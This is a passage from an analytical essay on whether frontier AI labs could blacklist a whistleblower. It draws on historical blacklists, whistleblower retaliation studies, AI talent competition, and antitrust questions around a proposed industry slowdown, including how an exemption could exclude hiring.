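An agreement to exclude someone is easier to keep secret, as well as to enforce, when there are few labs, because each additional lab adds people who might reveal it. If each lab independently has a 5% chance of leaking the agreement in any year, the chance of at least one leak is 19% a year with four labs and 64% with twenty.

If a leak would end the agreement, a 19% risk of one would reduce the effective value of *d* from 0.9 to about 0.73. The benefit needed to keep Joan out would rise from $0.22 million a year to $0.73 million, before counting fines, damages or bad publicity. For the $500 million team, it would rise from $56 million to $182 million.

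A single exclusion may be less likely to be exposed than a general no-poach agreement, because fewer people need to know about it. Google had to give its do-not-call list to hundreds of recruiters. One executive could keep Joan out of Lab B by phoning another, and the recruiter who rejected her would not need to know why.

Workers also can't count on other employers to expose a cartel. Gottfries and Jarosch argue that employers outside a wage-fixing cartel are unlikely to report it, because they benefit from the lower wages too. They cite a case in which the Justice Department alleged that American poultry processors had conspired over pay for two decades. An employer outside a blacklist gains little from Joan's exclusion, so it has less reason to protect the blacklist. But it may still prefer to hire her quietly rather than start a legal fight with three larger companies.

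If the labs are all reacting to the same rumour, there is no secret agreement to leak.

### Would jobs outside the labs be enough?

Joan could still look for AI work outside the frontier labs. Outside employers seriously constrain a wage-fixing cartel. Gottfries and Jarosch found that when a cartel holds down pay, outside employers expand and take its workers, which makes the cartel less profitable. They estimated that a cartel like the alleged one in the poultry industry would reduce wages by only 2–3% under normal conditions. With unemployment at 10% instead of 6%, it would reduce wages by about 6%, because outside employers could hire unemployed people instead of the cartel's workers.

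Outside employers discourage a lab from holding down pay, because the lab loses money when its engineers leave for a startup, but they do not constrain a blacklist in the same way. A lab that has excluded Joan loses nothing more when a startup hires her, and may benefit because she has less reason to sue.

Outside jobs make the threat less frightening to people still at the labs. Joan would earn $850,000 a year less in the $150,000 university post than in a $1 million job at a frontier lab, but only $400,000 less at a startup that paid her $600,000. A startup could also grow into a frontier lab and hire her to test its models, but very few could afford to become one.

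## What do documented blacklists in other industries show?

Employers have blacklisted people even in industries with dozens of companies. Hollywood studios shut out suspected communists after 1947, and British construction firms shared files on supposed troublemakers until 2009. The American football player Colin Kaepernick alleged that his league's 32 teams conspired to keep him out, but the two sides settled before anyone ruled on the claim.

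### Hollywood's public declaration

In October 1947 the House Un-American Activities Committee, which investigated suspected communists for Congress, questioned people from the film industry. Ten of them, mostly writers, refused to answer questions about their politics, and the House of Representatives cited them for contempt.

In *The Waldorf Statement* (Association of Motion Picture Producers), three producers' associations jointly announced that their member studios would fire the Hollywood Ten or suspend them without pay. No member would rehire any of the ten until he was acquitted, or had cleared himself of contempt and sworn that he was not a communist.

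The producers also promised not to knowingly employ a communist, or a member of any group that advocated overthrowing the American government. This agreement between employers was public, but it didn't specify whom to turn away apart from the ten. Hundreds more people came under suspicion in the early 1950s, and there was no single list of them, according to the history website Bunk. Studios took names from the committee's hearings, from the American Legion, a veterans' organisation, and from *Red Channels*, a 1950 pamphlet that named 151 people in broadcasting. To get off the blacklist, a person had to go before the committee, apologise for joining the Communist Party and name other people, who were then added to the blacklist.

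Tan and Wang (2024), in *McCarthyism, Media, and Political Repression*, measured the damage to careers by comparing 119 accused actors with 953 similar actors who had appeared alongside them before 1950. The two groups were equally busy until then. By 1954 the accused were appearing in about two fewer titles a year, counting each television episode as a title, and they did not catch up until 1957. Nearly all the lost work was in television. Accused writers lost even more, relative to how much they usually worked. Actors who cooperated with the committee suffered less, and after a year the effect on them was no longer statistically significant.

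People who had publicly opposed the committee, for instance by signing an advertisement against it, were 27 to 32 percentage points more likely to be accused later.

The studios' reasons for going along with this are less obvious, since a studio that ignored the accusations could have hired talented people its rivals were avoiding. One possible reason is that audiences would have stayed away. To test this, Tan and Wang looked at films released within six weeks of *Red Channels*, too soon for the studios to recast them. In cinemas in 26 large cities, films involving people named in the pamphlet earned no less than other films after it came out. In a Gallup survey for film producers, 85% of the audience could not name any witness who had defied the committee.

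The studios and broadcasters seem to have feared losses that had not happened. Martin Gang, a lawyer quoted by Tan and Wang, explained that certain organisations had threatened to picket any cinema showing a film that involved a listed person. Banks then refused to finance such films, and studios could not make films without the banks. In television, sponsors wanted to avoid offending anyone. A producer testified, "We quarantine everybody in the book," referring to *Red Channels*.

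Tan and Wang also considered whether the studios had wanted to get rid of communists all along and used the accusations to coordinate. They thought this unlikely, because American Legion leaders were still complaining about the industry's indifference in October 1951. If they are right, the studios' 1947 promise did little by itself, and much of the later blacklist came from employers separately refusing to hire the same people. The employers all feared the same banks and sponsors, so they did not have to agree on each name or even dislike the people they rejected.

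### People who had only worked with them

The blacklist may also have hurt people nobody had accused. Elizabeth Pontikes, Giacomo Negro and Hayagreeva Rao studied employment in American feature films from 1945 to 1960, looking at artists who were not blacklisted but had worked with someone who later was. Stanford GSB (2010), the business school where Rao taught, published the results.

| Artists with a blacklisted former co-worker | Fall in their chances of finding work |
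|---|---|
| All | 13% |
| Actors who had worked with a blacklisted writer | 20% |
| Artists who had appeared in a top-ten film | 16% |
| Similar artists in less successful films | 10% |
| Oscar winners | 9% |

If these are relative falls, an artist with a 50% chance of finding work would have had about a 44% chance after a former colleague was blacklisted. Having worked with that person once was enough to reduce the artist's chances, even if they had worked together before the blacklist existed.

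Tan and Wang found little sign that stigma spread to co-workers. Actors who had appeared with an accused person several times did not suffer more than actors who had done so once, as Tan and Wang would have expected if stigma spread through shared work. But if a single shared film did all the damage, as the earlier study found, both groups would have suffered equally and the test would not have detected the harm. The studies also measured different things, since most of Tan and Wang's titles were television episodes. The spread of stigma to co-workers is therefore plausible but less certain than the harm to the accused.

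If just having worked on Joan Pike's team made it even slightly harder to get jobs, her colleagues would have a reason to discourage her from speaking up.

### The construction industry's card index

From 1993 to 2009, many large British construction firms had an office called the Consulting Association check job applicants' names against a secret card index. Unlike a studio, which could look up a famous actor in a pamphlet, a construction firm might need a hundred electricians for one project and know nothing about most of the applicants.

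The Scottish Affairs Committee, a committee of British MPs, investigated the office. According to its report, *Blacklisting in Employment* (2013), the index came from the Economic League, founded in 1919 to fight what its members saw as subversion. The League closed in 1993 after the press and Parliament scrutinised it, but a group of construction companies wanted to keep using its files on building workers. One of them, Sir Robert McAlpine Ltd, lent £10,000 to buy the files and provided another £10,000 to set up the new office. Cullum McAlpine, a director of the company, became the office's first chairman. Ian Kerr, who had worked for the League since 1969, ran it.

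Each company paid an annual fee, initially £3,500, plus between £1 and £2.20 for every name it checked. Checking a hundred electricians added at most £220, which was trivial compared with the cost of a strike or a delay on a large project.

*Parliamentary report into blacklisting* (2013), a post on the left-wing political blog Left Futures, summarised Kerr's evidence about how a check worked. Each of 44 firms had a senior human resources manager as its main contact. The contact faxed a list of applicants to Kerr, who looked for them in the index. If he found a match, he telephoned the contact and read out the card, and the firm decided what to do. The committee found that the office destroyed the lists at the end of each day.

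The same contacts supplied the information on the cards. The committee's chairman, Ian Davidson, read some of the cards and published extracts without names. Because he chose the extracts, they do not show how common each type of entry was, but they do show what a company might hear about an applicant. Several concerned safety. One worker "drew H&S [health and safety] issues to the attention of site manager", and another had "showed signs of militancy over safety". An electrician was described on his card as undoubtedly competent but was not recommended, because he had been active in a trade union.

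Other entries were gossip or guesswork, such as speculation that two men were twins and an entry about a worker's girlfriend. One list had the names of at least 500 workers believed to have been on a London Underground project between 1997 and 1999, when there was a labour dispute.

Some workers suspected what was happening. In 2005 one man asked a friend who was a project manager why a company had not taken him on. The friend said he had failed its "security processing", and added that he was one of the best workers on the site. The man's card included this praise and a note that the company would monitor him.

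The committee rejected some companies' claim that this was not a blacklist, since in their view having a card did not automatically mean being refused work. It pointed out that none of the records was meant to help anyone find work. Some cards record that a company hired the person anyway, but another records that seven companies did not employ the same worker between 2001 and 2008.

The firms agreed to share information that made rejection likely, but each made its own decision and did not need to promise the others that it would reject anyone. This is a weaker commitment than the no-poach agreements between Silicon Valley executives, and it worked among 44 companies for years.

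### Thirty-two teams and one quarterback

Colin Kaepernick was a quarterback for the San Francisco 49ers. In 2016 he began kneeling during the national anthem before games to protest racism and police violence. He left the team in March 2017, and no other team in the National Football League (NFL) signed him.

In October 2017 Colin Kaepernick filed a grievance under the NFL's agreement with its players' union, which forbids teams to agree with each other or the league not to sign a player. Each team may still reject a player for its own reasons, so the lack of an offer did not prove an agreement, and Kaepernick had to show that the teams had acted together.

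If each of the 32 NFL teams had decided independently and had an 80% chance of rejecting Kaepernick, the chance that all of them would reject him would be about one in 1,300, which makes independent decisions look implausible. But if each team's chance of rejecting him was 95%, that figure rises to about one in five. The teams also shared reasons to avoid him, since every owner had seen the protests and the public anger about them. President Donald Trump told a rally in March 2017 that owners did not want to sign Kaepernick because they feared a nasty tweet from Trump. A team might also have thought Kaepernick was past his best or would cost too much.

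On 28 August 2018 the arbitrator, Stephen Burbank, refused the NFL's request to dismiss the complaint, according to Sports Illustrated's *Arbitrator Denies NFL's Request to Dismiss Colin Kaepernick's Collusion Complaint* (2018). He thought the evidence justified a full hearing but did not decide whether the teams had conspired.

The hearing never took place because the league settled with Kaepernick and with Eric Reid, a former teammate who had knelt beside him and filed a similar grievance (Price, 2019, *Colin Kaepernick Settles Grievance Suit With the NFL*). The terms were confidential, though the Wall Street Journal later reported that the two men received less than $10 million in total. Sports Illustrated's *Colin Kaepernick and Eric Reid Settle Collusion Grievance With the NFL* (2019) suggested that the league wanted to avoid a public relations disaster and that Kaepernick wanted to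 avoid his critics' scorn. If so, the settlement is weak evidence of who was right.

Reid's career complicates the allegation. He went without a team for about six months in 2018, and then the Carolina Panthers signed him while his grievance was still open. If there was an agreement against players who protested, it did not stop the Panthers. It might have covered only Kaepernick, who had started the protests and was much better known. But the same facts are also consistent with each of the 32 teams deciding on its own how much trouble each player would bring.

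### What whistleblowers report

These cases concern political suspects, trade unionists and a protester, few of whom had exposed wrongdoing. Surveys of whistleblowers come closer to Joan's situation, but they mostly measure what the original employer did.

For *Whistle-Blower Disclosures and Management Retaliation* (1999), Joyce Rothschild and Terance Miethe gathered accounts from whistleblowers across the United States. Of these whistleblowers, 69% had lost their jobs or had to retire, and 64% reported being blacklisted in their field. Retaliation was worst when the misconduct was systematic and part of how the organisation made its money.

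In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales started from frauds instead of whistleblowers, studying 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17% of the detected cases. Of the employees whose names were public, 82% said they were fired, quit under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. The figure excludes employees who stayed anonymous, who may have fared better because nobody knew whom to punish.

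Surveys of ordinary workers give much lower numbers. In the Ethics Resource Center's 2013 *National Business Ethics Survey*, about 21% of American workers who had reported misconduct said they had suffered retaliation. Many of them had probably reported minor problems to a manager, which is less risky than exposing a major fraud.

Part of the gap could also come from who responds. Suppose 1,000 people report wrongdoing and 100 of them lose their jobs. If half of those 100 answer a survey, but only 5% of the other 900 do, the survey includes 50 people who lost their jobs and 45 who did not. The rate of job loss would then be 53% among respondents, but 10% among everyone who reported wrongdoing.

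The 64% figure for blacklisting has another weakness, which is that it depends on people's beliefs about why employers rejected them. Like Joan, they could rarely know the real reason. The building workers, by contrast, had good reason to suspect a blacklist but no evidence until someone found the cards.

### How the exclusions ended

The Hollywood blacklist weakened as the political pressure eased. The gap between accused actors and their former co-stars stopped growing in 1954, when televised hearings damaged the reputation of Senator Joseph McCarthy, the best-known anti-communist campaigner. The gap closed around the time of his death in 1957, although it lasted longer for women and for people who had refused to cooperate. In 1960 Kirk Douglas, the star of *Spartacus*, insisted on a screen credit for its writer, Dalton Trumbo, one of the original ten. Universal Pictures agreed, which effectively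 ended the blacklist, according to EBSCO's *Hollywood blacklisting*.

*Destigmatization and Its Imbalanced Effects in Labor Markets* found that as the blacklist weakened, its victims' former co-workers faced a larger employment penalty than the victims did. The researchers attribute this to employers consciously correcting their prejudice against people on the list but not noticing their prejudice against those people's associates. Clearance may also have contributed, because associates who were never listed could not be cleared.

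The construction blacklist did not depend on the political mood in the same way. Some of its entries dated from the 1970s, and companies were still rejecting people listed on its cards in 2008. It continued after the Economic League closed because the companies bought the files, and it ended when the authorities took the cards.

Alan Wainwright, a former manager in the industry, helped bring that about by publicly describing the checks. A newspaper article in 2008 then drew the attention of the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator. The regulator raided Kerr's office in 2009 and found details of 3,213 workers, according to UK Parliament's *MPs call for evidence on blacklisting in employment* (2012). It closed the business and sent warning letters to 40 companies, according to UK Parliament's *Scottish Affairs Committee takes evidence on blacklisting from Ian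 Kerr* (2012). Kerr had to pay £5,000 for breaking data protection law but was not charged with blacklisting, which was not then an offence.

The seized cards let workers find out what companies had written about them and sue. In May 2016, eight construction companies apologised in the High Court and settled. The trade union Unite said 256 workers it represented would share more than £10 million, an average of about £40,000 each, with individual payments ranging from £25,000 to £200,000. Some of them received the money decades after the first entry on their card.

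A frontier lab would have little use for a card index, because it hires far fewer people than a construction firm, interviews them at length and can search for their names online. If Joan's dispute with Lab A was in the news, the article would serve the same purpose as *Red Channels* for any manager who wanted to avoid controversy. It would also stay online after the controversy had passed, as the cards stayed in Kerr's office. But a regulator that raided the labs might find nothing to seize, because an online search, unlike the construction firms' checks, does not involve asking another employer for information.

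## Are AI labs competing for staff or restraining each other?

The American frontier labs recruit openly from each other, often at enormous cost. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have publicly alleged a no-poach agreement between any two of them, and there is no known investigation or court finding of one. The closest case is in China, where DeepSeek reportedly made its investors promise not to recruit its staff.

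The lack of allegations is only mildly reassuring, because the Silicon Valley agreements stayed secret for years.

### Bids for researchers

In mid-2025 Meta began hiring for a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. It offered researchers at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies up to hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. Some offers compensated researchers for shares they would forfeit by leaving. Meta's rivals then hired key people from Meta and from one another.

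OpenAI offered more money and responsibility to people it wanted to keep. At least seven employees reportedly left for Meta anyway, but chief executive Sam Altman said OpenAI's "best people" had stayed, according to Harvard Program on Negotiation's *Employment Negotiations*. Lucasfilm and Pixar made their no-poach agreement to avoid this kind of bidding.

A year later Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI. Shazeer co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most language models. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) noted that Google had earlier paid more than $2 billion to bring in Shazeer and part of the team from his start-up, Character.AI. John Jumper, who won a Nobel Prize in Chemistry, left Google for Anthropic around the same time.

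Start-ups lose people too. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, left the company and was reportedly returning to OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). She was the fourth co-founder to leave within a year.

Andrej Karpathy's move to Anthropic in May 2026 attracted a lot of attention but is weaker evidence of competition between labs, because Anthropic did not hire him from a rival. Karpathy helped found OpenAI and left it for the second time in 2024. *The AI Talent War Has No Handcuffs Left* (The State of AI, 2026) points out that he had been independent since then and had started an education company. Anthropic hired him to build a group that uses its Claude models to speed up research on training new ones.

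### What the figures can show

The venture capital firm SignalFire found in 2025 that engineers at OpenAI were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than Anthropic engineers were to leave for OpenAI. The ratio between Google DeepMind and Anthropic was eleven to one, also in Anthropic's favor. The State of AI, a site run by a marketing company, reported both figures and attributed them to Anthropic's mission and culture.

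These ratios show the direction of movement but not the amount. A ratio of 8 to 1 could mean eight moves one way and one the other, or 800 and 100. SignalFire also found that Anthropic had kept 80% of the people it hired in the previous two years, which could be because they were content or because rivals had agreed not to recruit them. However, the steady flow of people into Anthropic makes it unlikely that OpenAI or DeepMind had an effective no-hire agreement with it.

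Keenable's *Meta raided OpenAI in mid-2025, then Anthropic drained Google DeepMind* counted 43 publicly reported moves by 38 researchers between February 2025 and August 2026, among seven employers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Thinking Machines Lab and Apple's model-building team. Twelve were from OpenAI to Meta, ten of them in June and July 2025.

The count is rough because it depends on which moves the press reported. It also covers only 38 people, equivalent to less than 0.2% of the 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers Zeki Data estimates for a slightly different group of companies. The figures show that famous researchers can move, but they are weak evidence about whether ordinary engineers unknown to the press can.

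They could also fail to reveal an agreement between two particular labs. Seven employers make 21 pairs, or 42 possible routes counting each direction separately. If 12 moves were on one route, the other 31 were among the remaining 41 routes, so at least ten routes had no reported moves. Some of those routes were probably empty because the companies are small or because nobody well known wanted to make that move, but a route closed by a no-poach agreement would look the same in the reports.

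A company can compete for staff with one rival while colluding with another, as Google did in 2007. It competed hard with Facebook but dismissed a recruiter for contacting an Apple employee. Someone who saw only the competition with Facebook would have concluded that Google competed freely for staff.

A modern agreement could be narrower still. Two labs might promise not to cold-call each other's staff, or might protect only one team, as Steve Jobs first tried to do with Apple's browser team. Either lab could still pay a fortune for a top researcher from a third company. Expensive recruiting is also weak evidence about Joan Pike's chances of being hired, since a lab might pay $100 million for one researcher and reject another because she had embarrassed her employer.

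The competition may not last, either. According to Axios, some researchers worry that they will lose bargaining power as AI systems take over more of their work. If so, a lab would gain less by breaking a no-poach agreement to hire a rival's team, but it would also save less by keeping the agreement. These changes could offset each other. In the model described earlier, halving both the gain from cheating and the yearly saving leaves the threshold for keeping the agreement unchanged.

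### DeepSeek's investors

DeepSeek took outside money for the first time in 2026, after several of its researchers had left. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told prospective investors in an online meeting in May that they could invest only if they promised not to recruit its staff or encourage employees to start competing companies. GMT Eight's *China’s DeepSeek Imposes Anti-Poaching Condition in First External Fundraise* (2026) traced the story to a Chinese outlet that covers fundraising, and noted that nobody had independently verified it.

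*DeepSeek无人创业* ("Nobody leaves DeepSeek to start a company"), a later Chinese article (冯, 2026), gives a softer account. It says Liang told investors that keeping the team stable was a core interest he could not compromise on. It adds that an investor who tried to lure people away would look ungracious, and that existing investors had no reason to unsettle the company. Investors may therefore have signed a promise, or simply understood what Liang wanted.

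Other accounts of Liang's remarks to investors are also uncertain. Fan and Li (2026) reported for Bloomberg, in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, that DeepSeek told prospective backers in July it was pausing its second funding round after posts about such remarks spread online. Bloomberg had not confirmed that the posts were authentic.

The condition matters here because one investor competes with DeepSeek. Tencent, which develops its own AI models, took part in the first round, according to China Money Network's *DeepSeek Pauses Funding Round After Viral Comments on US-China AI Competition* (2026). Tencent had hired the researcher Wang Bingxuan from DeepSeek in late 2025. If Tencent accepted the reported condition, it promised not to recruit from a competing AI developer, which would be a no-poach agreement. Neither company had commented on the report when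 GMT Eight published its article, and it is unclear what Tencent agreed to.

Fewer people seem to have left DeepSeek since the first round. Between November 2025 and April 2026 it lost well-known researchers to Xiaomi, Tencent, ByteDance and a self-driving car company, but 冯 found little news of departures afterwards. However, DeepSeek also gave share options to important staff. The company was worth more than 500 billion yuan (about $70 billion) and had only a few hundred employees, so even a small stake could make someone rich. The options might have kept people there without any promise from investors.

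An investor who learns confidential details about a company's staff might reasonably promise not to recruit them for a while. But that promise can expand into a broader no-poach agreement, as it did between Delivery Hero and Glovo.

### Contracts that delay a move

Most of the documented limits on AI researchers are in their own contracts. Google DeepMind uses non-compete clauses that stop some researchers in Britain from joining a rival for six to twelve months, according to Fortune (2025). DeepMind keeps paying them during that time, an arrangement known as garden leave.

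AI research moves quickly, and the next employer may not wait for a researcher whose contract pays them not to work for a year. One former DeepMind employee asked, "Who wants to sign you for starting in a year?" Nando de Freitas, a former director at the lab, publicly urged people not to sign such contracts.

If Joan worked in London under a clause like this, Lab A could keep her out of every rival lab for a year without contacting any of them. It could also enforce the clause selectively, releasing a colleague who left quietly but holding Joan to the full year. There is no evidence that DeepMind has done this to a dissenter.

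Lab A could not do the same in California, which has refused to enforce most non-compete clauses since 1872. Two laws that took effect in 2024 extended the ban to contracts signed in other states and required employers to tell workers that the clauses were void. The FTC tried to ban most non-compete clauses nationwide that year, but federal courts blocked the rule, and the agency dropped its appeal in September 2025.

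Employers also use non-solicitation clauses, under which people who leave promise not to recruit their former colleagues. Joan could still take a job at Lab B under such a clause, but it could prevent her from recruiting the rest of her testing team.

### Lawsuits over trade secrets

More than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI. Apple has sued, alleging that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information out of job candidates, Axios reported.

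By October 2026 OpenAI had filed its own case, alleging that an employee had shown Apple's senior leaders 1,000 files about an unreleased product (Canadian HR Reporter, *OpenAI trades lawsuit puts spotlight on competitor hiring*, 2026). Apple said there was no evidence for this and that it had procedures to stop new employees from sharing a former employer's information. Both sides' claims remain allegations.

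The two companies are hardly cooperating over staff, but suits like these could still make it harder to change jobs. Jasmine El Hamidi, an employment lawyer in Toronto, told Canadian HR Reporter that competitors rarely sue each other directly. She also warned that hiring senior people is riskier for an employer, because they have usually seen more confidential information. Hiring safety researchers can carry the same risk, since someone who tests an unreleased model knows what it can do and where it fails.

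Suppose Joan left Lab A with copies of her unfinished test results to show a regulator. Lab B might turn her down, even if it admired what she did, for fear that Lab A would sue and accuse it of wanting the results for itself. Lab A would not need to threaten anyone privately, as Jobs did when he raised Apple's patents with Palm, because Lab B could read about the Apple case in the news.

### Deals for people and technology

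Some companies hire a start-up's leaders and license its technology without buying the company. In August 2024 Google made such a deal, worth about $2.7 billion, with Character.AI and hired its co-founders and most of its staff. The Justice Department examined whether Google had designed the deal to avoid antitrust scrutiny, according to EMARKETER's *DOJ’s probe into Google-Character AI deal could influence future AI partnership scrutiny*.

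Senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal described a similar deal in a letter to the Justice Department and the FTC. In that $2.4 billion deal, from July 2025, Google hired the chief executive, a co-founder and the research team of Windsurf, which made an AI coding assistant.

These deals move people between companies, so they are almost the opposite of a no-poach agreement, but they can still leave workers with fewer employers to choose from. After Meta's deal with Scale AI, whose founder became Meta's chief AI officer, Scale cut 200 full-time jobs and stopped working with 500 contractors. Google, its largest customer, left because it saw Scale as part of a competitor. Workers Meta did not want therefore lost jobs at a company that might otherwise have kept growing.

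FTC staff warned in a January 2025 report that partnerships between cloud companies and AI labs could affect other developers' access to computing power and engineering talent. The report covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. Such a partnership would restrict workers' movement more directly if one partner had promised not to recruit the other's staff. A court might accept that promise as an ancillary restraint if the partners' joint work needed it.

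### How the rivals are connected

Shared directors and advisers helped no-poach agreements spread in Silicon Valley. The frontier labs have other connections, through investments and partnerships. Google reportedly owns about 14% of Anthropic, according to *The State of AI*. Microsoft, OpenAI's long-standing partner, committed up to $5 billion to Anthropic in November 2025, and Nvidia committed up to $10 billion, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

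Anthropic has also reportedly agreed to pay SpaceX, which owns xAI and competes with Anthropic for researchers, about $1.25 billion a month for computing power through 2029. In theory, SpaceX could threaten to disrupt this supply if Anthropic hired someone SpaceX disliked, but it would risk losing about $15 billion a year in revenue. There is no sign that an investor or supplier of any American frontier lab has made such a threat over hiring.

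The labs also exchange information through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that by April 2026 those three labs were using the forum to detect attempts by Chinese competitors to copy their models by training on the models' outputs. This work doesn't require the labs to discuss their employees, but it does put people at rival labs in regular contact for a legitimate reason.

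Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that month that his team discussed companies' information sharing and collaboration in AI "every single day". He declined to comment on the copying project specifically, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026), but said the department monitored such matters. He was also open to "creative solutions", as long as his team could still crack down on unlawful collaboration.

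### An agreement to slow down?

The most controversial contact between the labs was public. In July 2026 senior employees at several labs signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI research. In an essay published on 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged the whole industry to slow down and spend more effort on safety. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (xAI's successor) and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably the same day.

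Amodei recognized the antitrust problem and wrote that the government did not have to join the labs' discussions but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman was less cautious, writing, "We do not believe we need to wait for an anti-trust exemption", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

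On 18 September four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, seeking to represent subscribers across the country. They alleged that the four companies had illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly, which would make subscriptions less valuable. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) explained that they did not object to any one company slowing down by itself.

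*Buist v. Anthropic* relies on public statements and press reports instead of leaked emails. The plaintiffs described the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they treated Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to proceed without one as evidence of intent. They asked for an injunction and triple damages. The court appears not to have ruled by early December 2026.

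The companies asked for more protection than Amodei's essay had suggested. They approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption from antitrust liability that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration used "moat-digging" to mean that the companies were trying to keep competitors out. President Trump rejected calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". Neither Congress nor the regulators appear to have granted an exemption by early December.

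The plaintiffs in *Buist* do not allege that the labs agreed on hiring, and neither the public exchange nor the exemption request, as reported, was about hiring. In 2026, OpenAI separately accused Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg of colluding to undermine it. Lehane's comments to The Sacramento Bee (2026) described an attack on a competitor and its public mission and did not describe any promise about staff.

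*Buist* might still reveal something about hiring by accident. If the case goes forward, the plaintiffs' lawyers could ask for messages between executives, as in the Silicon Valley employees' lawsuit. But they would have little reason to ask about recruiting, and the judge might not let them.

### Why the labs want an exemption

A joint pause by AI labs could be valuable for safety and still break antitrust law. Nicholas Felstead, a policy fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, explains the problem in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026). A lab that stops alone may let a less careful rival overtake it, so each lab wants proof that the others have stopped too. But a detailed promise to stop, with inspections and penalties, looks very much like an agreement between competitors to limit output, which courts normally treat as per se illegal.

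The labs might lose even if they showed that the pause made people safer. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Labs that agreed not to hire Joan because she was a "security risk" could face the same objection.

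Congress has protected some cooperation between competitors before. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) discusses two examples. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason, and damages can be limited to actual losses. The act does not cover agreements to restrict output, so Felstead suggests adding a narrow, time-limited exception, subject to outside review, for output restrictions that demonstrably reduce risk. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 goes further by providing that companies do not violate antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats for security purposes.

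Felstead also proposed less ambitious measures. The Justice Department and the FTC could write new guidance on safety work, as several groups requested when the agencies asked for comments in 2026. A lab could describe a particular project to the Justice Department and ask for its view in advance.

### Keeping hiring out of an exemption

Felstead wanted any exemption to have conditions that stop it from becoming cover for ordinary collusion, but he did not work out what those conditions should be for hiring. The wording would matter a lot, because a no-poach agreement is one way of slowing AI development. If Lab B can't recruit Lab A's best team, it will probably make slower progress. An exemption for "any agreement to slow frontier AI development" could therefore protect a no-poach agreement by accident, or at least let the labs argue that it does.

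A safer exemption would list the activities it covers. The table suggests how Congress could treat some likely requests.

| What the labs might want to do | Exempt it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Share results of tests for dangerous abilities | Yes | The results need not identify any employee |
| Share reports of leaks and other incidents | Yes, without employees' names | A name could work as a warning not to hire that person |
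| Limit the size of training runs during a pause | Yes, with a time limit and outside review | The limit applies to computers, though labs may then need fewer staff |
| Limit the number of researchers each lab employs | No | This restricts hiring directly |
| Stop recruiting from each other during a pause | No | This is a no-poach agreement |
| Protect engineers lent to a joint safety test | No | Ordinary antitrust law already allows a limited promise if the project needs it |

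Incident reports carry the greatest risk for whistleblowers. Suppose Joan, a member of Lab A's testing team, copies confidential results and gives them to a regulator. Lab A then tells the other labs that an employee leaked test results to an outsider. The other labs could learn how to prevent leaks without knowing Joan's name or that the outsider was a regulator. If Lab A names her, every lab has the same reason to reject her, even without an agreement not to hire her.

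The hardest case is an employee who really stole a model for a foreign government. The other labs would have good reason to want that person's name. Lab A could give it to the police or the FBI, who could investigate and warn other companies if necessary. That would be slower than calling a rival's security team directly, but it would prevent Lab A from deciding by itself that a whistleblower is a thief.

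Congress could also add an explicit exclusion. The 2015 cybersecurity law, for example, does not permit price-fixing or boycotts. That wording might cover an agreement to blacklist Joan, but it is less clear whether it covers a no-poach agreement. A clearer sentence would be: "This exemption does not cover any agreement or exchange of information about the recruitment, hiring, pay or references of a current, former or prospective worker."

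The exclusion would be easier to enforce if the labs had to keep records of what they shared and let the Justice Department inspect them. The records would make it harder to circulate a person's name in an official safety report, though they would not capture a private phone call between two executives.

Congress could avoid much of the problem by requiring every frontier developer to stop at the same danger threshold. As Felstead pointed out, companies that obey a law are not conspiring with each other. The labs would then have less need to negotiate a pause among themselves, and they wouldn't need an exemption broad enough to cover their hiring.

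## What has happened to AI employees who spoke out?

Jan Leike publicly criticised OpenAI when he left in May 2024, and its competitor Anthropic hired him within two weeks. Most of the other critics in the table below founded organisations or joined nonprofits. There is no public evidence that any lab asked other labs to reject these critics, but few of them have said whether they applied to another lab.

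| Person and employer | What they said | How the job ended | Employer's account | Next job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timnit Gebru, Google | Large language models carry serious social risks | Left in December 2020; says Google fired her | She resigned, and her paper fell short of Google's standards | Founded a research institute |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, OpenAI | OpenAI's security was too weak | OpenAI fired him in April 2024 | He leaked information | Founded an investment fund |
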